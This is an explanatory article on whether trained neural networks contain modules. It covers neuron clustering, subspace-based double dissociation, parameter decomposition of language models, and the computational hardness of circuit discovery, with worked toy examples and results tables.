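Weight decay, a standard part of training, resembles a connection cost but can have the opposite effect. Suppose two units carry the same signal. A third unit can receive it through one connection of weight 1, with a penalty of 1² = 1, or through two connections of weight 0.5, with a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours the two connections, while a penalty per connection favours the single one. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that weight decay alone produces no modules. Tomoda and colleagues' results suggest that weight decay can still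 strengthen modules once another pressure has started to separate them.

Ordinary training has no equivalent of connection length, because the network's units have no positions in space. Researchers can add one, but its effect may depend on how the network learns. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which penalising connection length made a learning network more modular, but other researchers could not reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

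Dropout is the only common technique in Qian and colleagues' comparison that produced modules without serious side effects. It works like their noise, because switching off a very active unit disturbs the network more than switching off a quiet one. But they tested it on a small network whose four inputs were already separate, and finding the independent parts of a photograph or a paragraph is much harder.

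Training on many kinds of examples might act like Kashtan and Alon's changing goals, since different tasks can share subproblems. A language model, for instance, needs grammar both to translate a letter and to summarise one. However, each adjustment during training usually averages over a random mixture of examples, while Kashtan and Alon's populations had time to adapt to one goal before the next replaced it. A network trained on such mixtures never has to switch goals, so it gains less from being easy to rewire.

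## Do trained neural networks contain modules?

Ordinary training puts little pressure on a neural network to become modular, but the network may still have modules. Researchers are unusually well placed to look for them, because they know every weight exactly and can disable any part and rerun the network. What they find depends mostly on what they treat as the network's basic elements. At first they grouped neurons, the network's individual units. Later they looked for directions in the activity of a whole layer, or split the weights into parts that can each span many neurons.

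### Groups of neurons

We can search a neural network for modules in the same way as a network of proteins or phone calls, by treating neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as edge strengths. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes such a search in image classifiers, ten for each collection of images. After training, the experimenters pruned each network by deleting many of its connections, then divided the neurons into four groups by spectral clustering. This method uses the slow patterns of a random walk on the network, much as the pattern for the eigenvalue 0.98 picked out the two floors of the cat's house.

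They scored each division by its n-cut. To calculate this, they found the share of each group's total connection strength that leads outside the group, then added up the shares. A lower n-cut means the groups are better separated. They then shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered every shuffled network the same way.

Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled versions. About two thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits did too, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, did. Even the networks that passed this test were "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The test also favours finding modules a little, because shuffling a layer's weights does not preserve each neuron's total connection strength, whereas the edge-swapping test for ordinary networks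 preserves every node's degree. Some of the difference in n-cut could therefore come from a few strongly connected neurons.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), the follow-up by Filan and colleagues, compares each network with 50 shuffled versions of it and covers convolutional networks as well as simpler ones. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones. Networks trained with dropout, pruning or both were often more clusterable than all 50 shuffled versions. This agrees with the evidence that dropout and penalizing connections encourage modules.

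Clustering a network's weights can identify structural modules, but showing that they are functional modules requires testing what they do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod et al., 2021) measured how much a network's performance dropped without a given cluster and how consistently the cluster's neurons responded to the same input features. It then compared the clusters with random groups of neurons. By these measures, even clustering based on weights alone found important and coherent groups. But a group can be important because every task needs it, so these results don't establish a double dissociation.

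In *Are neural nets modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started from the functions instead. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask for each subtask that keeps the weights the subtask needs and switches off as many others as possible. The network has specialised if the masks for two subtasks keep different weights, and it has a reusable part, like a procedure in a program, if the masks keep the same weights for the same operation wherever it occurs. They found that common networks fail at reuse. A network may learn the same operation twice, in different weights, which limits how much shorter a modular description of it can be.

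Later work suggests that neurons are a poor choice of element for many networks. In most language models and many other networks, a single neuron responds to a mixture of seemingly unrelated features, so no grouping of these neurons would give each group its own function.

### Directions instead of neurons

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that a network's computation can be modular even when its neurons are unspecialised. Suppose two neurons carry two signals, a for one task and b for another. If the first neuron's activity is a and the second's is b, disabling either harms only one task.

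If the activities are instead a + b and a − b, disabling either neuron harms both tasks. The network still has two modules, each spread over both neurons, because the sum of the activities depends only on a and the difference depends only on b. Removing the sum while preserving the difference harms only the first task.

In a third case, the activities are a + b and b. On a graph with one axis for each neuron, changing a moves the activity along the first axis, while changing b moves it along a diagonal. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so rotating the axes cannot line them up with both, because the axes stay at right angles. A linear map that can also slant the axes separates the signals, since subtracting the second activity from the first gives a, and the second activity is already b.

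Saha and colleagues turn these cases into three levels of modularity. They take the list h of all the activities in a layer and apply a map Q, so that

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The block z_A is meant to serve function A, z_B is meant to serve function B, and z_res holds whatever remains. Each block is a subspace, a set of directions in the layer's activity. At the unit level, Q is a permutation, which only reorders the neurons. At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the axes of the layer's activity space. At the linear level, Q may be any invertible map whose condition number, the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest, stays below a limit.

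Every permutation of this kind preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does, and every rotation is an invertible linear map. The best map at a more general level therefore does at least as well as the best one at the level below. The interesting results are the level at which the separation first appears and the size of the gains, rather than the mere fact that scores rise.

### Training the map and testing it

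For recurrent networks trained on known tasks, Saha and colleagues learn Q together with two simple readouts, one trained to answer task A from z_A alone and the other to answer task B from z_B alone. Each subspace is then sufficient for its task, but the network may not actually use it. To test this, they rerun the whole network on new trials with z_A set to zero at every time step, then do the same with z_B.

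They summarise the result in a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0 )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own subspace is missing, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops when the other task's subspace is missing. The index is positive only if the smaller of s₁ and s₂ exceeds the larger of c₁ and c₂. Any positive value therefore also passes Shallice's check, which compares the two drops on each task.

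In one of their experiments, a network of 256 units receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue tells it which of the two to report. Averaged over ten networks, accuracy was as follows:

| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended falls are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. On these averages the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The scale runs to 1, but the highest index one could expect here is about 0.37, so the result is about three quarters of that. Every answer is one of two options, so a network that guesses is right half the time, and a fall of more than about 37 points would require it to be systematically wrong. Only the linear maps achieved this result. Permutations and rotations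 gave an index near zero however many directions each subspace received.

In the last row of the table, removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered the score on each task by about 15 points, so the network also has a shared part, or some spare copies of what the subspaces carry. Similarly, the toy clock's chime needed parts from outside its own group.

### When the neurons are modules and when they are not

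The other recurrent networks learned eleven tasks at once. Saha and colleagues focus on two that need different computations. In one, the network reports the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained some networks with softplus units, whose output is always positive and can grow without limit, and others with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1.

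Earlier work by Yang and colleagues had found clusters of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh ones. Saha and colleagues find the same contrast. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of units varied much more in one task than in the other, against 30 per cent in the tanh networks. The double-dissociation index then gives:

| Map | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units sorted by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
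| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better way to sort the tanh units raised their index only to 0.08. A researcher looking for modules among the neurons would therefore find them in a softplus network but miss them in a tanh network, although both networks perform the tasks with over 95 per cent accuracy and keep the two computations largely separate.

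An answer counts as correct if it falls within a fifth of the circle centred on the right direction, so chance accuracy is about 20 per cent and the index can be at most about 0.8. Only the softplus networks come close to this maximum. The two computations overlap more in the tanh networks, even under the best map.

In the softplus column, the general linear map scores 0.70, below the rotation's 0.73, even though a general linear map can do everything a rotation can. Training evidently does not always find the best map. Saha and colleagues try to limit this problem by starting each linear map from the trained rotation. Every 100 rounds, they estimate how selectively the current map would harm the two tasks, and at the end they keep the map with the best estimate. They therefore select for something close to the index they later report, though the final test uses separate trials.

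### Could the map create the separation?

A general linear map of 256 activities has more than 65,000 adjustable parameters, so it might be able to find two subspaces in any network, even one without modules, just as a search for a high modularity score finds groups in a network with random edges. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test for this possibility.

The most convincing controls use the networks that report motion or colour. Each learned map was compared with 100 random maps that stretch by the same amounts but in random directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, against 0.26 for the learned maps in this experiment. New maps trained after the correct answers were shuffled gave 0.01. No random or shuffled map matched the learned map for the same network, so neither the freedom to stretch nor the training procedure produces a double dissociation on its own.

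The method also finds little or no separation where functions should not be separable. Some of the eleven tasks share most of their computation. For pairs of such tasks, such as comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing two shown with a delay between them, the index never exceeded 0.052, even when Saha and colleagues chose the most favourable subspace size and limit on stretching. In an image model, they tried to separate the content of a picture of a digit from the digit's category. The method found no separation, as expected, because the exact content determines the category. It did separate content from style in the same pictures.

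These controls counter the objection that the map can produce modules for any two functions, but the researcher still has to choose the functions. Because the map is trained on the correct answers to two chosen tasks, it can confirm that a network separates motion and colour, but it cannot reveal a division that nobody thought to test. Spectral clustering does not require choosing functions in advance, but it also does not show what the clusters do.

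### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues also tested pretrained image and language models. These have no pair of tasks with known answers, so the researchers used pairs of inputs instead. They matched each picture with one that has the same content in a different style, and with another that has the same style but different content. Training moves pictures with the same content closer together in the content subspace and pictures with the same style closer together in the style subspace, while pushing unrelated pictures apart. The training set contained 640,000 pictures, made by combining 800 photographs with the styles of 800 paintings.

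For testing, they combined each of 100 new photographs with each of 100 new styles, making 10,000 pictures. Each picture shares its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. They looked up each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio is how often neighbours in the style subspace share the picture's style, divided by how often neighbours in the content subspace do. The content ratio is calculated the same way, with style and content swapped. A ratio of 1 means that the subspaces do not separate style from content.

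| Model | Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Base | Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Swin Base | Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Swin Base | Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt Base | Linear map | 15.3 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Linear map | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Swin Base is a transformer, and the other two are convolutional networks. In Swin Base, sorting the units barely separates style from content, while a linear map separates them much better. The resulting content subspace contains little style, but the style subspace still contains a good deal of content. In the content subspace, a picture's nearest neighbour shared its style only 14 per cent as often as in the style subspace. In the style subspace, the nearest neighbour shared the picture's content 69 per cent as often as in the content subspace.

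The ResNets are the exception. For the five that Saha and colleagues tested, both ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map. Their convolutional design does not explain this, since ConvNeXt and the older VGG networks are also convolutional and separate well. Saha and colleagues suggest that the ResNets encode style in a way that linear maps cannot easily separate. The ResNets may instead have discarded most of the style by the layer tested, the last one before the output. Style retrieval was weak in every subspace, which would fit either explanation. Searching an earlier layer could help distinguish them.

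For language, the two functions are syntax and meaning. A sentence's partners are a paraphrase and a sentence with the same grammatical template but different words. In the test for meaning, one paraphrase competes with 70 sentences that share the template, and the test for syntax reverses the numbers. The score is 0 if both subspaces find the right partner equally often and 1 if only the intended subspace ever finds it. Based on the single nearest neighbour, the scores were:

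| Model | Map | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 410M | Linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 XL | Linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The paper's main text mistakenly attributes Pythia 410M's scores to GPT-2 XL. The caption names Pythia 410M, and the appendix lists the same scores for that model and different ones for GPT-2 XL. This error does not affect the conclusion, because in both models a rotation separates syntax from meaning far better than sorting units does.

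It is less clear that the first subspace represents syntax in general. In one of the paper's examples, sentences with the same template also share the words "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that tracked such small words and their positions could do well on this test without representing much grammar.

### Finding information is not the same as using it

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and meaning, dissociate under ablation. For these models, however, the evidence comes from retrieval, in which they measured which pictures or sentences lay close together in each subspace. They did not test whether a model with its content subspace removed could still recognise textures but not objects, which they name as a natural next step.

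Their own recurrent networks show why that step matters. An older method finds the single direction that best predicts the motion signal, and another that best predicts the colour signal. These directions accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in motion and 76 per cent in colour. Yet removing either one changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not depend on them even though they carried information about the signals.

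A further weakness of the retrieval results is that nearest neighbours depend on distances, which a linear map can change by stretching some directions much more than others. In some settings, the learned maps had condition numbers of about 10,000, so they could magnify a faint trace of style that the network barely uses. The ablation tests don't have this problem, because stretching a subspace doesn't change what is left after removing it. Shuffling the labels for content and style brought both ratios back to about 1, so the separation does reflect something in the model, though it may be faint.

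Saha and colleagues used each subspace to predict the brain activity of people looking at photographs. The style subspace was better at predicting activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace was better for the higher areas associated with recognising objects. The map was trained without brain data, so this is a fair test of whether the two subspaces carry different kinds of information, though it doesn't show whether the model computes with them separately.

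### Splitting the weights

A subspace describes the activity of a layer. Some researchers prefer to split the weights, because the weights determine what the network computes. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for several lists of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. A component can include a small part of many weights in several layers, so it doesn't have to correspond to individual neurons.

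*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting a network's weights into components with three properties. The components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input (minimality), and each should have as low a rank as possible (simplicity). A weight matrix of rank one detects a single pattern in its inputs and writes a single pattern to its outputs, and a matrix of rank five is the sum of five such matrices.

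Attribution-based parameter decomposition first estimates how much each component affected the output for a given input. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. Two other terms in the loss penalise the components for failing to add up to the original weights and for having high rank.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five input features into a two-dimensional layer and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and the network needs each column only when its feature is present, so the five columns are the natural mechanisms. The method found components that pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns, with an average similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 per cent too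 small. Standard matrix factorisations could not have found these five components, because they give at most two for a matrix of rank two.

Another network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so most neurons contributed to several functions, and no grouping of the neurons could give each function its own module. The method still found a component for each function. Braun and colleagues then disabled half of the components at random. The output hardly changed if they spared the components for the functions in use, and got much worse if they disabled those too. Some components also helped compute a second function.

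### Deciding what can be left out

The method had practical problems. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the user had to say in advance how many components an average input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a method that divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. There can be more of these pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Training then works as follows:

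1. For each input, a small auxiliary network assigns every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays whole, while one with g = 0 may lose any amount, from nothing to everything.
3. It runs the network with these altered weights and penalises any change in the output. It also does this while altering one layer at a time.
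4. It penalises high values of g, so that the auxiliary network declares as many subcomponents as possible unimportant.
5. It penalises any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

The random amounts in the second step make the test strict. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other out on some input. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed all the unimportant pieces together could classify both as unimportant. Removing only one would change the output, and random removal will eventually do this.

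With the five features, the new method recovered the directions to three decimal places and the sizes to within 1 per cent. It also solved a problem on which the earlier method had failed. Bushnaq and colleagues added to the network a matrix that passes its two inputs on unchanged. The correct answer is five pieces for the original matrix and two for the new one. The method started with 20 pieces for each matrix and ended with five non-negligible pieces for the original and two for the new one.

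The two methods disagreed about the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Both found 100 parts, one for each function, in the matrix leading into the neurons. In the matrix leading out, the earlier method also found about 100 parts, which Braun and colleagues took to be the mechanisms. The new method found one part of rank 50, which is active whatever the input. Bushnaq and colleagues think the new result is correct and blame the old one on a badly chosen setting, though they admit they were unsure beforehand which result to expect.

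So the mechanisms of this toy network were not really known. The new answer reproduces the original computation more cleanly, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the test was supposed to supply an independent standard. The new method's answer also depends on a setting. If the penalty on importance is too heavy, it too splits the outgoing matrix into about one part for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues can recognise this as a mistake because the output becomes less accurate, but the right setting would be harder to identify in a large network, where accuracy is never perfect.

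### Language models

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They applied it to GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, but used only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. Processing both sentences required 96 subcomponents. Suppressing two of them in the first layer made "basketball" much less likely after Bryant's name, and suppressing another made "golf" much less likely after Woods's. Each change had little effect on the other sentence. This is a neat double dissociation between two facts, but it is very limited evidence about the rest of the network.

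In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They used a new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to divide 24 weight matrices (all of them except those that translate between words and activity).

Its loss has five terms. Three are familiar: the output should change little when supposedly unimportant subcomponents are randomly removed, few subcomponents should be important for any input, and the subcomponents should nearly add up to the original weights. For the fourth, adversarial term, the method searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. The fifth term penalizes importance more heavily for subcomponents that are important often. Without it, one rank-one subcomponent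 could do several unrelated jobs for different inputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some did even with it.

The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, and training left 9,972 in use. On average, 205 of these mattered for any one token (a word or part of a word). Many have a role that is easy to state. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words about position in time. In repeat runs with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Rival methods, which model the network's activity instead of its weights, used nearly all the parts they were given. The number of subcomponents in use did not grow with the number available, which suggests that they reflect the network rather than the method's settings.

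The results are also evidence against treating the network's built-in parts as its modules. A transformer's attention layers, which move information between words, consist of separate units called heads. Researchers often study one head at a time, and this model has a head that attends mostly to the previous word. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents that span several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent words in every head that had shown it strongly.

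### How good is the decomposition?

Bushnaq and colleagues report figures that help to judge whether the decomposition is valid in Rivelli's sense, which requires its parts together to behave like the original. The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The last column translates it into how much of the original model's training would have been enough to do equally well:

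| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Explaining each prediction by the 205 or so important pieces therefore means explaining a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training, though its text still looks similar to the original's. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants to know roughly how the model chooses a pronoun, but not for one who needs to rule out a rare behaviour, because the missing part may contain what the model learned late in training.

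The gap is larger when the opponent chooses which unimportant pieces to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, on a scale where 0 means no change. The difference was 0.8 when the opponent had 20 steps to choose and 25 when it had 160. They concede that the decomposition is not at all robust to this, but argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. However, unimportant pieces were defined as ones that could be removed in any combination, and removing some combinations changes the predictions a lot.

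For the same number of active parts, the decomposition reproduced the model's output better than the rival methods did. However, Bushnaq and colleagues had trained it to match the output, whereas the rivals learned to match the activity in each layer. When they trained all the methods on the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead, though the rivals did worse when the test differed from the training.

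The economy criterion also requires the description to be shorter. Each subcomponent takes between about 1,500 and 3,800 numbers to write down, depending on the matrix. A single prediction has a short description, because the 205 subcomponents that matter for one token take less than a million numbers, or under 3 per cent of the 28 million weights that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. But all 9,972 subcomponents take between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the description of the whole network may be no shorter than the original weights.

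Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, and say that a network without this property could not be divided into functional units. Their results partly support the assumption, because a small share of the model's pieces accounts for most of the computation on any given token. Explaining how 205 of these pieces together produce one prediction is still a separate problem. In one case they understood the pieces well enough to rewrite by hand part of how the model predicts emotions. This is direct evidence of the kind of control a functional module should offer, though only for one behaviour in a model far smaller than those in commercial use.

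## How hard is it to find the circuit behind a behaviour?

A researcher who wants to know how a language model chooses a pronoun can look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that carries out this behaviour, without dividing up the whole model. A partition puts every component in exactly one group, whereas a circuit usually leaves most components out and may share some with the circuits for other behaviours.

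Finding a circuit sounds easier than partitioning a network, because a large network has far fewer subsets of components than partitions. The number of subsets still doubles with each extra component, so a network of 100 components has about 10³⁰. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. For example, a fast algorithm can find the cheapest way to connect a hundred towns by cable, even though the number of possible layouts is enormous.

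In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out which searches for circuits have fast algorithms and which probably don't.

### What counts as a circuit

They study multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of neurons sends its outputs to the next. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results also matter to anyone who searches a transformer neuron by neuron. Several kinds of circuit are of interest:

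- A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the whole network even with every other neuron switched off.
- A necessary circuit contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, so removing it leaves no sufficient circuit intact.
- An ablation circuit is a set of neurons whose removal changes the output of the whole network.
- A patching circuit can replace one output with another. The researcher runs the network on one input but gives these neurons the activity they had on a second input, and the network then produces the second input's output.

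Each kind can be local or global. A local circuit has to work for one input or a known list of inputs, and a global circuit for every possible input. If a bank uses a network to decide on loans, a local sufficient circuit might reproduce one applicant's refusal, while a global one reproduces the network's decision on every possible application.

A sufficient circuit is minimal if no set of its neurons can go without spoiling it, and minimum if the network contains no smaller one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the difference with a toy network that has two on/off inputs, a and b, and six components:

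| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | b | a | a | a XOR b | a XOR b | 0 |

The output is the XOR of all six values. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do 4 and 5, so the output always equals b. Components 2 and 4 form a minimal sufficient circuit, because a XOR (a XOR b) equals b but neither component gives b by itself. The minimum circuit is component 1 alone.

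### Which searches are hard

Adolfi and colleagues obtained these results, among others:

| Task | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find an ablation circuit of limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a patching circuit of limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a necessary circuit of limited size | NP-hard | NP-hard |
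| Count the sufficient circuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |

An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Finding a sufficient circuit for one input is in NP because running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it. Computer scientists can translate any problem in NP into the problem of deciding whether some setting of true/false variables satisfies a logical formula, which existing programs can often solve quickly.

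Even checking one proposed circuit is difficult when it must agree with the network on all inputs, because a network with 100 on/off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations. The global search for such a circuit belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems ask whether there is some x such that a quick test succeeds for every y. Here x is the circuit and y is the input. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. If so, the global search cannot be efficiently translated into a question about a single logical formula.

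The search is hard even in shallow networks, since the hardness proof for one input needs only four layers, including the input and output. It is also W[1]-hard even when the numbers of inputs and outputs, the weights and the circuit itself are small, which is strong evidence that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. The time needed to find k neurons among n therefore probably grows as a power of n that increases with k. The search is tractable if the network is both shallow and narrow, but only because such a network has few neurons.

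Settling for a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't help much either. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for sufficient circuits can guarantee a size within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. These results don't rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size. For necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues rule out such a guarantee for any fixed multiple of the minimum.

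They studied how hard it is to count sufficient circuits because a heuristic might easily find one if there were very many. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a problem in NP, and its hardest members are probably much harder than NP-complete problems. In the paper's main text, they also call counting for all inputs #P-complete, but their proofs show only that it is #P-hard.

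### How a clique can hide in a neural network

The proof for one input starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some k people in a friendship network all know one another. We can use the earlier network of six people, A to F, who form two triangles joined by an edge, and look for three people who all know one another. We build a neural network with 15 neurons:

- one input neuron;
- six person neurons, each of which switches on when the input is on;
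- seven friendship neurons, each of which switches on only if both people in the friendship are on;
- one output neuron, which switches on only if at least three friendship neurons are on.

When the input is on, every other neuron is on too. Suppose we want a sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons. It must include the input and output neurons, which leaves six. The output needs at least three friendship neurons, which leaves at most three neurons for people. Three friendships among three people form a triangle, and the circuit for A, B and C is one solution.

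To look for four people instead, we set the output neuron to require six friendships and allow 12 neurons. No circuit qualifies, because any six of the seven friendships involve all six people, so the circuit would need 14 neurons, including the input and output. A fast method for finding circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly, even among thousands of people.

This neural network only copies its input, since the output is off when the input is off. Finding the circuit is hard because the network has a huge number of redundant routes from input to output, and the researcher wants the smallest combination that works. Training a network to copy one bit would be unlikely to produce this structure.

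### Quasi-minimal circuits

One way to get a fast algorithm is to search for a quasi-minimal circuit instead of a minimal one. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal stops the circuit from working. The other neurons may be superfluous.

To find one, Adolfi and colleagues put the neurons in some order and imagine removing them one by one. The output is correct when the whole network is present and wrong when nothing is left, so at some point removing a single neuron must turn a correct output into a wrong one. The algorithm finds such a point by binary search, which halves the range at each step.

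Suppose we remove the toy network's components in the order 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and test every stage on all four inputs:

1. With three components removed, components 1, 2 and 3 remain. Their XOR is b, which is correct, so we look later in the sequence.
2. With four removed, components 1 and 2 remain. Their XOR is a XOR b, which is wrong.
3. These stages are next to each other, so we stop. The circuit is components 1, 2 and 3, and the breaking point is component 3.

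Components 2 and 3 are unnecessary, since component 1 can produce the right output alone. The algorithm missed this because removing either 2 or 3 without the other makes the output wrong.

The order of removal strongly affects which circuit the algorithm finds. If we remove component 1 first and continue upwards, the output is wrong with three components removed and also with only component 1 removed. The algorithm then returns the whole network, with component 1 as the breaking point. This is a valid answer, because any network with a single indispensable component is a quasi-minimal circuit of itself. A researcher can choose to remove seemingly unimportant neurons first, but that doesn't guarantee a small circuit.

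The binary search needs only about 20 tests for a million neurons, and the same idea works for patching circuits. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm exists for quasi-minimal circuits that must work on all inputs.

Some other useful questions are also tractable. Suppose a researcher suspects that 20 neurons back one another up, and wants to know whether the output stays the same whichever five are removed. This robustness check is coNP-complete in general, but 20 neurons have only about a million subsets, so the researcher can test each one on a given input however large the network is. Adolfi and colleagues say in their text that the check is also tractable for all inputs, but their table of results lists this as proved only if the network also has few input neurons.

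It is also easy to find neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample. The researcher runs the network on both sets and compares the neurons' activity. However, the network may not use those neurons for that concept.

### Why pruned circuits fail on new data

ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, searches for circuits by greedy pruning. It starts with the whole network, tries removing one connection at a time, and leaves a connection out if the behaviour barely changes. It runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues think it is unlikely to solve the search problems they proved hard. They argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can resemble the circuits it is meant to find.

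In the toy network, greedy pruning stops at five components, whatever order it tries them in, although one is enough. It removes component 6, which is always 0, but removing any one of the other five changes the output. To get further, it would have to remove both components of a cancelling pair at once.

Adolfi and colleagues use this account to explain three common complaints about published circuits: many contain superfluous parts, results vary widely between tasks and settings, and a circuit that matches the model on test data may fail elsewhere. The toy network supports their explanation of the first two, since pruning left unnecessary components and the binary search gave very different answers for different orders.

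Their explanation of the third complaint needs a qualification. If a researcher tests circuits on 100 sentences, even a perfect algorithm with unlimited computing time would return only the smallest circuit that works on those 100. That circuit might fail on other sentences, perhaps more often than a pruned circuit would, because it has no spare parts. This failure comes from testing on a limited list, though the hardness of the global search helps explain why researchers don't look for a circuit that works on every input.

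*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) measures this kind of gap exactly, though for inputs instead of neurons. It studies a digit classifier that sees an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 of the blocks are enough to reproduce every decision, but 15 are necessary on all 4¹⁶ possible inputs (about 4.3 billion). For each of the four additional blocks, a pair of inputs proves that the block is necessary. In one pair, the inputs differ only in the top-left block but get different predictions.

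Many of those 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like a digit, so a post office could reasonably ignore them. They still matter to someone worried about an attacker who can submit any image.

Checking whether a system can do without a given input variable is coNP-complete in general, even if the system chooses between only two actions. Simas could check the digit classifier because it has the structure of a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs that share one prediction. If two leaves with different predictions can agree on all the remaining blocks, the omitted blocks were needed. Simas could therefore compare pairs of leaves instead of testing billions of inputs.

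### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Researchers usually define a behaviour by a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and replacing a few of them can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this. Its method runs any circuit-finding algorithm many times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and counts how often each component appears. The certified circuit includes components that appear in nearly every run and excludes those that almost never appear. The method leaves the rest undecided.

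Suppose each run drops each example with probability 0.9, and a component needs to appear in more than 95 per cent of runs. If someone changes five examples, all five are absent from 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of runs. The changes can therefore affect at most 41 per cent of runs, and the component still appears in more than half of them. The number of changes that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

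where p is the probability of dropping an example and τ is the required share of runs. Here r is 5. Covering many changes means dropping nearly everything. For r to reach 50, p must be above 0.986, so a set of 1,000 photographs would leave about 14 for each run.

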